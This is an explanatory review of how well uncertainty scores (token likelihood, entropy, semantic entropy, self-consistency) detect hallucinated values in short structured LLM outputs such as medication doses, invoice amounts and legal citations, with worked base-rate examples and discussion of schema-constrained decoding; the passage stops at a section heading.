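# How reliable is uncertainty-based hallucination detection for short structured outputs?

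## What the detector has to do

Large language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens. People use them to fill in forms, pull amounts out of invoices, answer questions about medicines and find citations for legal briefs. Some of the answers are wrong, and these tend to look just like the right ones. Uncertainty-based hallucination detection tries to identify the wrong answers without looking anything up. It uses the model's own probabilities, or how much its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly, to compute a score that should be higher when the answer is wrong. An organisation can then send the high-scoring answers to a person and let the others through. The open question for short, exact answers is whether the score is reliable enough to decide which ones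 can reach a doctor, a court or a database unchecked.

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on everyday questions about two over-the-counter painkillers. Asked a real Reddit question about paracetamol, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, approved 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. The 4,000 mg total is within the general daily maximum, but each dose is double the 1,000 mg that the study's rules allow at one time. The models had to reply in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. A reply like this one can fill every field, use the right unit and add up correctly while approving twice the permitted single dose.

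ChatGPT made up the citation *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), and lawyers in a New York injury case put it in a court filing. It has the parties, volume, reporter, page, court and year in the right order. Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, reported that the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit had confirmed that the court never issued such a decision. The docket number belongs to a different case, and the volume and page lead to *J.D. v. Azar*, a real decision of another court. The lawyers later produced what purported to be the text of the opinion, and its legal analysis, which Castel called gibberish, showed that it was fake. A citation is too short to contain that kind of nonsense.

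Software can guarantee a structured output's format without checking whether its values are correct. A structured output fills named fields in a fixed format, such as a form or a JSON record. Developers define that format in a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. In its documentation for *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI promises that responses will adhere to the schema, with no required field missing and no value from outside a permitted list. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that the provider turns the schema into a grammar, which at every step rules out tokens that would break the format. If the schema requires a number in a dose field, the field will contain one, but nothing in the procedure compares that number with the drug label or the patient's chart.

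Output that fits its schema often contains wrong values. Nearly all the models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) produced valid JSON, but the best of them got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was text, 67.2% when it was an image and 23.7% when it was audio. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for training models to fill schemas, the outputs complied with the schema by construction, but about a third of their values still needed correction. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) therefore advises teams to report validity and correctness separately.

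A hallucination is a plausible model output that is factually wrong or unsupported by the source it was meant to follow. The detector has to check each entity, meaning a single dose, date, name, amount or citation. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) worked with entities because they have clear boundaries in the text and a checker can look them up. This approach suits forms even better, since a field often holds just one entity. But a real entity can still be wrong in context, because a dose is right only for a given drug, patient and interval, and a case supports only certain points of law. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors state a false relation between real things. The New York filing had such errors too, as opposing counsel reported that the few cited cases they could find did not support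 the points at issue.

An uncertainty score is a number that is higher when the model is less sure. A gate uses this score to decide whether to release an output, which means passing it on unchecked, or hold it for review or refusal. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, write the gate as a single condition. For a question x with score r(x), the system answers if r(x) ≤ τ and abstains otherwise, where τ is the threshold.

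### Recalling, copying and deriving

To fill a field labelled "dose", the model may have to recall the usual dose from its training, copy the dose from a prescription in the prompt, or calculate it from the patient's weight. These tasks are very different, but the answer looks the same in each case.

The invented *Varghese* citation is a failure of recall. The model had no document to consult, so it could rely only on what it had learned in training, and the citation could be checked only against facts about the world. If the model had learned nothing definite, many different names and numbers might fit about equally well, and an uncertainty score may be able to detect that kind of doubt.

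Copying is different because the right answer is in the prompt. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, give the example of an invoice for $1,530.00 dated February 12, 2024. They work at Cleanlab, the company behind the scoring method they propose. The output in their example has the right vendor and currency, but it gives the total as 1530.50 and the date as 2024-02-31. A calendar check would catch the date, since February has no 31st, but the total is a validly formatted amount, so catching that error requires comparing the field with the invoice. If the invoice itself misstates the amount, a faithful copy is correct for the task but factually wrong, so whoever labels the errors must first choose which standard to apply. Obeso and colleagues chose world knowledge. Their method does not explicitly target text that contradicts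 a supplied source, so its results are weak evidence about a detector for copied fields.

The paracetamol answer belongs to the third kind of work, derivation, where the model has to apply a rule or do a calculation. A model can know the facts and still get this wrong. When Kousar and colleagues put the dosing facts in the prompt, all eight models improved, but the best, GPT-5.6-terra, still answered only 67.0% of the questions correctly. A hand-written rule checker is not an easy alternative, since the one they built could process only 16.5% of the questions. Derivation is also needed outside medicine. One of Goh and Mueller's datasets asks for the number of rows in a table or the largest value in a column, which the model must work out by counting or comparing because the table does not state it.

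### One thousand doses

Suppose a hospital asks a model for 1,000 doses and 50 are wrong. The base error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before any gate, is then 5%. Rates like this are realistic for structured work. In Goh and Mueller's tests, GPT-5 got 5.1% of fields wrong on financial news, 2.1% on personal data and 23.3% on insurance claims.

At a given threshold, the detector's recall is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Suppose recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 10%, roughly what Obeso and colleagues got on long text from their best probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations). The detector then flags 35 of the 50 wrong doses and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so 27% of its 130 flags are on wrong doses.

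The gate releases the other 870 doses, so coverage, the share of outputs released, is 87%. Those 870 include the 15 wrong doses that the detector missed, which makes the residual error rate, the share of released outputs that are wrong, 1.7%.

If the model improves until only 0.5% of its doses are wrong and the detector stays the same, it takes 10,000 doses to find 50 errors.

| | Base error rate 5% | Base error rate 0.5% |
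|---|---|---|
| Doses | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong doses | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong doses flagged | 35 | 35 |
| Right doses flagged | 95 | 995 |
| Share of flags that are true | 27% | 3.4% |
| Doses released | 870 | 8,970 |
| Wrong doses released | 15 | 15 |
| Residual error rate | 1.7% | 0.17% |

The released doses are ten times safer because the model is better, but the flags are much less useful. A pharmacist now reads about 29 of them to find one error, up from 4, and may well stop reading closely. These figures assume that the detector does as well on the better model's errors, which is optimistic, since Obeso and colleagues found that all their probes did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones.

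The general rule is short. With base error rate π, recall R and false positive rate F,

residual error rate = π(1 − R) / [π(1 − R) + (1 − π)(1 − F)].

When errors are rare, this is close to π(1 − R)/(1 − F). For the hospital's detector that is π/3, so the gate cuts the error rate to about a third of its starting value, whatever that value is. A hospital that starts at 5% and wants 0.1% would need a recall of 98.3% at the same false positive rate, which means missing fewer than one of the 50 wrong doses.

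Some detectors get closer on short answers. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the best probe from Obeso and colleagues reached 95% recall at a 10% false positive rate. Semantic entropy, which groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread across the groups, reached 55%. In the 1,000-dose case, those figures would leave residual error rates of 0.3% and 2.6%. Because the recall figures come from trivia questions, neither residual rate is a reliable estimate for dosing on a ward.

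### Why a good AUROC does not settle the matter

Papers on detection mostly report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing scores because it needs no threshold and does not depend on the base error rate, but a gate's results depend on both. A hospital runs its gate at one threshold, on its own mix of right and wrong doses, so it needs to know the residual error rate and the number of doses held under those conditions.

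The two measures can disagree about which detector is better. On mathematics problems with the same Llama model, Obeso and colleagues had one probe with an AUROC of 0.875 and another with 0.864. At a 10% false positive rate, the first caught 65% of the wrong answers and the second caught 69%. A gap that small may be noise, but an invented case shows that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. Suppose 15 of the wrong doses among the earlier 1,000 share the lowest possible score with 900 of the right ones, and the other 35 wrong doses score above everything else. The AUROC is then 0.84 if ties count as half, which sounds respectable. Yet no threshold can separate the 15 from the 900, so the hospital must release all 915 of those doses or none. If it releases them, at least 1.5% of the doses it releases will be wrong.

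Phillips and colleagues ran into this floor when they tested Ministral 8B, a small open model, on biomedical questions. Using entropy-based scores, they could not get the error rate among released answers below 15% while still releasing a useful share. Their models were all small and were wrong on roughly 30% of questions, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to larger systems. But the floor exists because some wrong answers get entropy scores as low as those of right ones, and that could happen in a model of any size.

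A low residual error rate means little without the coverage, because a gate can achieve it by holding nearly everything. When Obeso and colleagues used their probes to make a model abstain on trivia-like factual questions, meaningfully reducing hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they judged impractical. Both the residual error rate and the coverage depend on the threshold, which developers normally choose using a calibration set of labelled examples kept apart from training and testing.

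### Ordering review or releasing unchecked

The 70% detector is a good tool for a hospital that plans to check every dose anyway. A pharmacist who starts with the 130 flagged doses finds 35 errors, while 130 doses picked at random would contain six or seven. The advantage is larger at the lower base error rate, where the 1,030 flagged doses contain 35 errors and the same number picked at random would contain about five. If she then checks the remaining doses, she also finds the 15 errors the detector missed. Because a miss only delays finding an error, almost any score that beats guessing is useful for this job.

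When the detector decides which outputs to release, nobody reads the 870 it doesn't flag. Every error it misses reaches a patient, so the hospital needs good evidence about how reliable the detector is in the range of scores where it raises no alarm. Review can easily turn into release as well. If staff never finish the review queue, the outputs they don't reach are released unread, and the point where they stop each day becomes the threshold.

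Goh and Mueller recommend using their scores to prioritize human review, but they also describe teams that handle 1–5% of cases by hand and automate the rest. That can work only where the model is already right on nearly every document. On their benchmark, the best result was 77% of documents with every field correct. At that rate, if a team held back the worst 5 documents in every 100, 18 of the 95 released would still contain an error, even with a perfect ranking.

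In some settings, the law already forbids releasing unchecked output. Castel noted that existing rules give attorneys a gatekeeping role over the accuracy of their filings. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) held in the English High Court case *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources before using it in their work. A lawyer under that duty must check every citation, however low its score, so a detector can only help decide which ones to check first.

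## Scores from token probabilities

A language model might write "12.5 mg" as four tokens: "12", ".", "5" and " mg". Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and depend on the prompt and the tokens already written. The model computes them anyway, so a developer who can access them can get an uncertainty score with almost no extra computation.

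The simplest score is the negative log-likelihood, which papers on detection often just call likelihood. For the token xᵢ, it is

−log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A token with probability 1 scores 0, and the score rises as the probability falls. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.4 gives 0.92 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

Likelihood considers only the token that the model wrote. Entropy takes in the alternatives too. If p(v) is the probability of token v at the current step, the entropy is

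−Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model writes "12" with probability 0.4. If two other numbers share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.09. If six others share it, the entropy is 1.75, because the model has more ways to go. The likelihood score is 0.92 in both cases.

Both scores measure how predictable the text is to the model, not how likely the dose is to be right. The model can split its probability between two spellings of a correct drug name, or assign high probability to a wrong dose.

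### From four tokens to one dose

A gate needs one score for the whole dose. Suppose the four tokens of "12.5 mg" have probabilities 0.4, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.999. Their product, 0.38, is the probability that the model writes exactly this string. The sum of their negative log-likelihoods, 0.98, is the same information on a different scale.

Many detectors take the mean instead, which here is 0.24, equivalent to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 0.78 per token. This makes the dose look fairly reliable, although the model gave 60% of its probability to something other than "12". An entity made of four tokens at 0.78 each would get the same score. Extra text makes this worse. If the field also says how often to take the drug, and that adds four tokens at 0.999 each, the typical probability rises to 0.88 even though the model is no more certain about the number.

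Detectors average the token scores because their sum grows with length. A citation of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a combined probability of 0.36, slightly lower than that of the dose.

| Way of combining the token scores | "12.5 mg" | 20-token citation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| First token | 0.92 | 0.05 |

The high total is appropriate if the missing 5% at each token goes to other volume and page numbers, because every token is then another chance to be wrong. It is misleading if the 5% goes to other ways of abbreviating the same court.

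The maximum reflects the model's uncertainty about "12", but it reacts just as strongly to a harmless choice between "mg" and "milligrams". A first-token score doesn't account for errors later in the output. In Goh and Mueller's invoice example, the model gave the total as 1530.50 instead of $1,530.00. The error is in the cents, so a first-token score would normally cover only correct digits.

### Where a wrong answer starts

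Some evidence supports paying special attention to the first token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. They recomputed the token probabilities for four open models (Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2), each with about 1,400 to 2,000 marked passages. They then grouped the hallucinated tokens by position in the passage and tested how well each group could be distinguished from tokens outside any marked passage.

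Entropy detected the first hallucinated token with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5 with every score tested. A likely reason is that once a model has generated the wrong surname or year, the rest of the passage can be an ordinary continuation of it. The median marked passage was six to eight tokens long, so averaging over a passage of that length would combine one informative token with five or more that carry almost no signal.

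These results are less encouraging for a single dose than they look, because the first token's AUROC varied heavily within individual responses, and a gate has to act on individual responses. Snel and Oh also relied on annotators to mark where each wrong passage began. A form's schema shows where each value starts, but the value may go wrong only halfway through, as the invoice total did. When Snel and Oh checked whether position alone explained the pattern, they left out the first token of each response, because its probabilities differ from those of later tokens whether or not it is hallucinated. If the whole response is one short answer, the detector may be relying on that token.

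### Correcting the raw scores

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) compares likelihood and entropy with three scores meant to separate uncertainty about facts from other kinds of uncertainty.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) deals with synonyms. It takes the model's ten most probable alternatives at each step and passes them to a natural language inference model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is

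−log [P(same) / (P(same) + P(contrary))],

where P(same) is the total probability of alternatives that preserve the meaning and P(contrary) that of alternatives that contradict it. Alternatives that do neither drop out. Suppose a model writes "acetaminophen" with probability 0.4, and its alternatives are "paracetamol", the same drug, at 0.35, "ibuprofen" at 0.15 and "the" at 0.1. To keep the example simple, treat each word as one token. The likelihood score is 0.92. If the classifier recognises the synonym, CCP compares 0.75 with 0.90 and gives a score of only 0.18. With a number the correction should do little, because 25 is not another way of saying 12.

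Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) reduces the influence of unimportant words such as "is". It multiplies each token's negative log-likelihood by a weight that reflects how much the sentence changes when that token is removed. The weight is 1 minus the similarity between vectors representing the sentence with and without the token. But this can also discount words that matter. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a biography mentions the town of Santa Cruz. Removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" left the sentence very similar to the original, so SAR gave the name a low score. A digit in a dose may well have the same problem, since a sentence about 12 mg closely resembles one about 12.5 mg.

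Focus makes three corrections at once. It scores only keywords, which a language-processing tool picks out by word type, and sets every other token to zero. It reweights the probabilities by how rare each word is in a large collection of documents, so that a correct but unusual name does not look doubtful merely because common words compete with it. And it carries uncertainty forward. For a keyword,

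score = own uncertainty + 0.9 × weighted average of the earlier tokens' scores,

where "own uncertainty" combines likelihood and entropy, and the weights come from the model's attention, the internal numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. If a doubtful surname scores 2.0 and gets half the attention, it adds 0.9 to the score of the next keyword, however predictable that keyword is.

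This last correction addresses the pattern Snel and Oh found. Yeh and colleagues saw a similar one across whole sentences. In their data, the share of hallucinated words rose from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 36% in the last six, while likelihood missed more errors as the sentence went on. Focus missed fewer errors towards the end, but it also flagged more correct entities there. A JSON record is also written in order, so an early wrong field could make later fields seem certain in the same way.

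### What HalluEntity measured

To test the five scores, Yeh and colleagues built a dataset called HalluEntity. They started with 183 ChatGPT biographies from an existing dataset, which had already split each text into small factual statements and checked them against Wikipedia. They removed the cases where ChatGPT had refused to answer, leaving 157 biographies. GPT-4o then divided the text into entities and labelled them using the checked statements, and the researchers verified and corrected its work by hand. The final dataset has 18,785 entities, averaging 1.63 words each, of which 15% are hallucinated.

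The researchers then got token probabilities from seventeen open models, ranging from the small phi-2 to Mixtral-8x22B, and averaged the token scores for each entity. The results below are for Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta.

| Score | AUROC | Precision at best F1 | Recall at best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
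| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Precision is the share of flagged entities that are wrong, and F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. The last two columns use the threshold that gives each score its best F1 on this dataset, which is more favourable than a threshold fixed in advance. Even so, CCP reached its best F1 by flagging essentially every entity. Its recall is 1.00 and its precision is 15%, the share of all entities that were wrong.

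Based on the Focus figures, if 150 of 1,000 entities were wrong, the gate would flag about 260 entities, 99 of them wrong. It would release the other 740, including 51 wrong ones, for an error rate of about 7%. With Likelihood, the gate would flag roughly 620 entities, and about 10% of the rest would still be wrong. Reducing the error rate from 15% to 10% doesn't justify holding back more than 60% of the output.

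These figures come from the first version of the paper. The journal version, *HalluEntity* (Yeh and colleagues, 2025), has the same number of biographies, entities and models and the same overall finding. It found that scores based on individual token probabilities flag too much, and that scores that use context do better but still fall short. Focus was the best of the five scores with every model family, and the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Moving to a larger model in the same family usually improved results by less than 0.01. The only exception was Gemma 2, where Focus gained 0.12 in AUROC between the 9B and 27B versions.

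All the scores did poorly on biographies where fewer than 10% of the entities were hallucinated, with a best F1 of only around 0.2. The scores may still have distinguished correct entities from hallucinated ones as well as they did elsewhere, because a low error rate reduces precision and F1 by itself. With Focus's overall recall and false positive rate, a base error rate of 5% would reduce precision to about 15% and F1 to about 0.25. This is the same base-rate effect as in the hospital example.

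A more serious limitation of the dataset for short fields is that ChatGPT wrote the biographies but other models scored them. Llama3-8B's probabilities measure how likely ChatGPT's text is under Llama3-8B, so an obscure fact that ChatGPT got right can look doubtful because the smaller model never learned it. A gate on a model's output would normally use that model's own uncertainty, and the AUROC of 0.57 doesn't measure how well that uncertainty reveals the model's own mistakes.

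Besides doses and names, the "entities" include ordinary words such as "he" and "on", which the researchers labelled as not hallucinated. This probably inflates Focus's AUROC, because Focus sets the scores of such words to zero. Suppose 60% of the correct entities were words of that kind and every wrong entity was a keyword. Focus could then score the keywords at random and still reach an AUROC of 0.80, because it would rank each wrong entity above the 60% and, on average, above half of the other correct entities. In the real data, some wrong entities are not keywords, and Focus probably does better than chance on the keywords. But Yeh and colleagues found that it flags many correct names. Filtering out words like "he" and "on" doesn't help with a form, where nearly every entity is a name or a number.

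Likelihood, by contrast, may do better on short fields than its 0.57 on biographies suggests, though results on biographies can't confirm this. A sentence in a biography can start in many ways, and an actor's films can be listed in any order. These choices create uncertainty that has nothing to do with whether the claims are true. A field labelled "date of birth" leaves much less room for them.

HalluEntity remains difficult for more recent detectors. *Enoki* (2026) compares several kinds of detector on the dataset. The best system reached an AUROC of 0.80, and GPT-5.2, prompted directly to find the errors, reached 0.78. Focus with a small 2024 model has about the same AUROC as GPT-5.2, a far stronger model. The best system was well ahead on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more heavily on false alarms. It scored 0.55, compared with 0.40 for Focus in the earlier study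 and 0.37 for GPT-5.2.

### Doubt about the format

Likelihood scores can overstate uncertainty when the same answer can be written in more than one way. For example, if a model gives "500 mg" a probability of 0.5 and "0.5 g" a probability of 0.45, the likelihood score is about 0.7 or 0.8, depending on which it outputs. That is close to the score for a coin toss, even though 95% of the probability is on the same dose. Dates, currency symbols, trailing zeros and abbreviated case names cause the same problem.

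A developer can add up the probabilities of equivalent strings if a program can recognise them and the model returns enough alternatives. It is usually easier to design the schema so that each answer can be written only one way. If a numeric field is called "dose in milligrams", the model has to write a 500 mg dose as 500, and most of the remaining uncertainty should concern the amount. However, if the source gives the dose in grams, the model must do a small calculation instead of copying the number.

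Rules for merging equivalent formats should not be too loose, because "0.5 g" is a thousand times "0.5 mg" even though the two strings differ by only one letter. If the model splits its probability between them, all the uncertainty is in the unit. A first-token score would miss it, and a mean over all the tokens would dilute it.

### Probabilities under a schema

A schema also changes the probabilities themselves. When the grammar rules out a token, the software sets its probability to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again. If A is the set of permitted tokens, a permitted token v gets the new probability

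p(v) / Σ p(u), with the sum over all u in A.

Suppose a form asks how a patient takes a drug and permits only "oral" and "intravenous". The prescription is illegible, and without this restriction the model would write "unclear" with probability 0.90, "oral" with 0.09 and "intravenous" with 0.01, again counting each word as one token. The schema removes "unclear", so the probability of "oral" rises from 0.09 to 0.90 and its likelihood score falls from 2.41 to 0.11. A gate that uses the adjusted probabilities would rank this entry among the safest on the form.

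Because the software applies the rule one token at a time, it can also make the model write a value that would otherwise be unlikely. Suppose a field permits only "500 mg" and "250 mg", and the model starts with "500" with probability 0.6 and "250" with probability 0.4. After "500", it strongly favours micrograms and gives " mg" a probability of only 0.1, but after "250" it gives " mg" 0.9. Without the schema, the probability of "500 mg" is therefore 0.06 and that of "250 mg" is 0.36. With the schema, " mg" is the only permitted unit, so its probability becomes 1 in both cases. The model then writes "500 mg" 60% of the time, and the " mg" token scores 1 even though its probability after "500" was 0.1 without the schema.

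Forced tokens also raise any average over the whole record. Braces, quotation marks and field names have a probability of 1, or close to it, whether or not the values are right. If eight such tokens surround the four tokens of "12.5 mg", the typical probability per token rises from 0.78 to 0.92. A detector should therefore score only the tokens of the value and, where the software allows it, use the probabilities from before the adjustment. The share of probability that the schema removed is also a useful warning, and was 90% for the illegible prescription. Adding "unclear" to the permitted values is simpler still, because the answer itself can then indicate doubt.

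The size of these effects depends on the model and the schema. A team can measure them by running the same documents with and without the schema and comparing how well the scores find wrong fields. Goh and Mueller's benchmark gives only indirect evidence, because all its outputs came from structured-output modes and so it does not isolate the schema's effect. They used the average log-probability of the tokens to find documents with at least one wrong field, and its effectiveness varied widely between models. They averaged over each document rather than scoring each field, which can hide a single doubtful value. They were also comparing this baseline with their own company's method. The result is a good reason not to accept or reject whole records based on an average, but it shows little about a score computed on a single field.

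### Models that hide their probabilities

Some widely used models do not expose token probabilities, so outside users cannot compute these scores. Goh and Mueller had to leave the scores out for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, neither of which exposed token probabilities when they ran their tests. They add that Anthropic's models do not expose them either.

Some scores cannot be computed with partial access to the model. Likelihood requires only the probability of each generated token. Entropy requires the whole distribution, or an approximation from the top few alternatives, and CCP, as Yeh and colleagues ran it, requires ten alternatives per token. Focus also requires the attention weights, which in practice means running the model locally.

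A team can instead have an open model score the text that a closed model wrote, as the HalluEntity experiments did with ChatGPT's biographies. The score then depends on what the open model has learned. This may work for a dose copied from a prescription, since both models can be given the prescription. For a dose or a citation recalled from training, a high uncertainty score may mean only that the fact was missing from the open model's training data, and a low one may mean that both models learned the same mistake.

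## Scores from repeated answers

A developer who cannot see a model's token probabilities can ask it the same question several times and use the spread of answers to estimate roughly how the model divides its probability. The answers can differ because the software normally draws each token at random. If the model gives "500 mg" a probability of 0.8, about eight runs in ten should produce it.

A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and scales the results so that they add up to 1. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, and at 0.1 the second falls almost to zero.

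### From ten answers to one number

Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree with the answer given. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, call the strictest version the exact match rate. For K samples, it is

(number of samples identical to the answer given) / K.

Subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score.

The simplest version of semantic entropy has four steps:

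1. Sample K answers to the same prompt.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group.
3. Estimate each group's probability, p(C), as its share of the K answers.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ p(C) log p(C).

Suppose a model fills in a dose field ten times and writes "500 mg" six times, "0.5 g" twice and "250 mg" twice. Comparing the exact strings gives three groups. Converting the answers to milligrams first gives two groups, of eight and two answers, with an entropy of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

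| Grouping | Group shares | Entropy (nats) | Agreement with "500 mg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| After unit conversion | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.8 |

The entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ.

Self-consistency scores a particular answer, while semantic entropy scores the whole set of answers. If the form contains "250 mg", that answer's self-consistency is 0.2, but the entropy is 0.50, the same as if the form contained "500 mg". A gate that uses entropy should therefore release the majority answer, or at least check that the answer on the form belongs to the largest group.

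Repeated samples of a citation can agree on some parts and disagree on others. Suppose ten samples all name the same parties and reporter but give five different volumes and eight different pages. Grouping them by case name gives one group and zero entropy, so the gate releases the citation. Grouping them by the whole citation gives at least eight groups and near-maximum entropy, which correctly flags the citation but doesn't show which parts are uncertain. Scoring each part separately shows that the name is stable and the volume and page are not. The model may have invented the case, or the case may be real and the model never learned its location. Either way, a reader is unlikely to find it at the page given, so the gate should use the score of the most uncertain part rather than an average.

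### The errors that semantic entropy targets

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at the University of Oxford developed semantic entropy and described it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), building on a 2023 paper by three of them. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, plus one at 0.1 that they treated as the model's best answer. They used GPT-3.5 to group the ten answers by meaning and GPT-4 to compare the best answer with a reference answer. Their main version weights the sampled answers by their token probabilities. The version that only counts answers, as in the dose example, did about as well.

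Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 across six open models and five sets of questions, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a trained probe.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only some hallucinations, which they call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D. They exclude consistent errors that a model learned in training or that come from systematically bad reasoning, and they state that the method does not guarantee factual accuracy.

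The experiments also provide little evidence about copying from a source text. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes with them. The answers scored in the main tests were full sentences, and the models were from the Llama 2 generation.

An average AUROC on general questions can't support the claim in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a perspective article for clinicians, that semantic entropy is "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". At the recall that Obeso and colleagues measured on trivia, semantic entropy would only about halve a hospital's error rate. Bouchard and Chauhan got a similar result with Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, on real search queries. When they kept only the answers that scored above 0.6 on their best sampling-based measure, which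 runs from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 28% to 63%, but more than a third of the remaining answers were still wrong.

On very small models, semantic entropy can be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found this tendency when testing four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using five samples at temperature 0.7. Cherif attributes it to the models converging on common misconceptions while phrasing correct answers in varied ways. Self-consistency did better, with an AUROC of 0.638 over all 600 responses. The test had only 150 questions, a third of them from a set designed to elicit misconceptions, so it probably exaggerates the problem for larger models. It still shows that a team has to check such a score on its own model before relying on it.

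### Why grouping is the weak step

In the dose example, failing to match "0.5 g" with "500 mg" nearly doubles the entropy, so the gate may hold a dose it could have released. Merging "250 mg" with "500 mg" is worse because it reduces the entropy to zero, so the gate releases the dose with no sign of disagreement.

Semantic entropy usually groups answers by entailment, so two answers count as the same only if each follows from the other. This suits paraphrases, but it treats extra detail as a difference in meaning. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a digital television service had launched, it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method counted this as uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full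 sentence that also gave the year his book appeared. On a scale where 1 means full entailment, the pairs averaged 0.291. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports an extreme case in which several samples named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details, and the entropy rose almost to its maximum. Extracting the short answer before grouping solved the problem. A form field already contains just the short answer, as long as the schema leaves no room for commentary.

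*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard entailment models often fail to match a number in digits with the same number in words, yet wrongly match dates that are close together. To correct this, the paper's method converts numbers to digits before grouping answers and checks dates level by level.

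Entailment models can fail completely on text that doesn't look like ordinary prose. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), an entailment model put all the sampled programs into a single group for over 80% of prompts in Python and SQL, a database language. The resulting scores were near chance, and grouping the programs by what they do worked better. Comparing whole JSON records this way may also fail, because they look more like code than sentences.

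Text embeddings are the main alternative. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings should get nearby vectors. But similarity in meaning is a poor standard for comparing doses. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details. As an example of a difference that matters, they give market share growing by 2% versus 20%.

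For structured outputs, a parser can avoid most of these problems by splitting each answer into parts, converting them to a standard form and comparing the values.

| Pair of answers | Same value? | What the parser needs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mg / 0.5 g | Yes | A table of units |
| 12 / twelve | Yes | A rule for number words |
| 2% / 20% | No | A numerical comparison |
| 1998 / 1 October 1998 | Depends on the field | The precision the field requires |
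| 925 F.3d 1339 / 925 F.3d 1393 | No | Separate volume, reporter and page |

A parser can't determine whether 03/04/2024 is in March or April unless the schema fixes the order, and it needs a lookup table to match citations of the same case in two different law reporters. If an answer can't be parsed, the safest choice is to put it in its own group, which raises the entropy and makes a hold more likely. Refusals also need a rule, because ten answers of "unknown" would otherwise count as perfect agreement. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, they set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

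*Anchor and Check* (2026) compared two ways of grouping short answers to two sets of factual questions, exact match after normalisation and a small entailment model. Compared with exact match, the entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. Of 200 pairs it had merged that were checked, 8% were clearly wrong. The losses are modest and may be specific to that entailment model, but these were ordinary factual questions, where paraphrases should have given entailment an advantage. Fields such as doses and page numbers have even fewer paraphrases for entailment to match.

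### Embedding-based grouping on short answers

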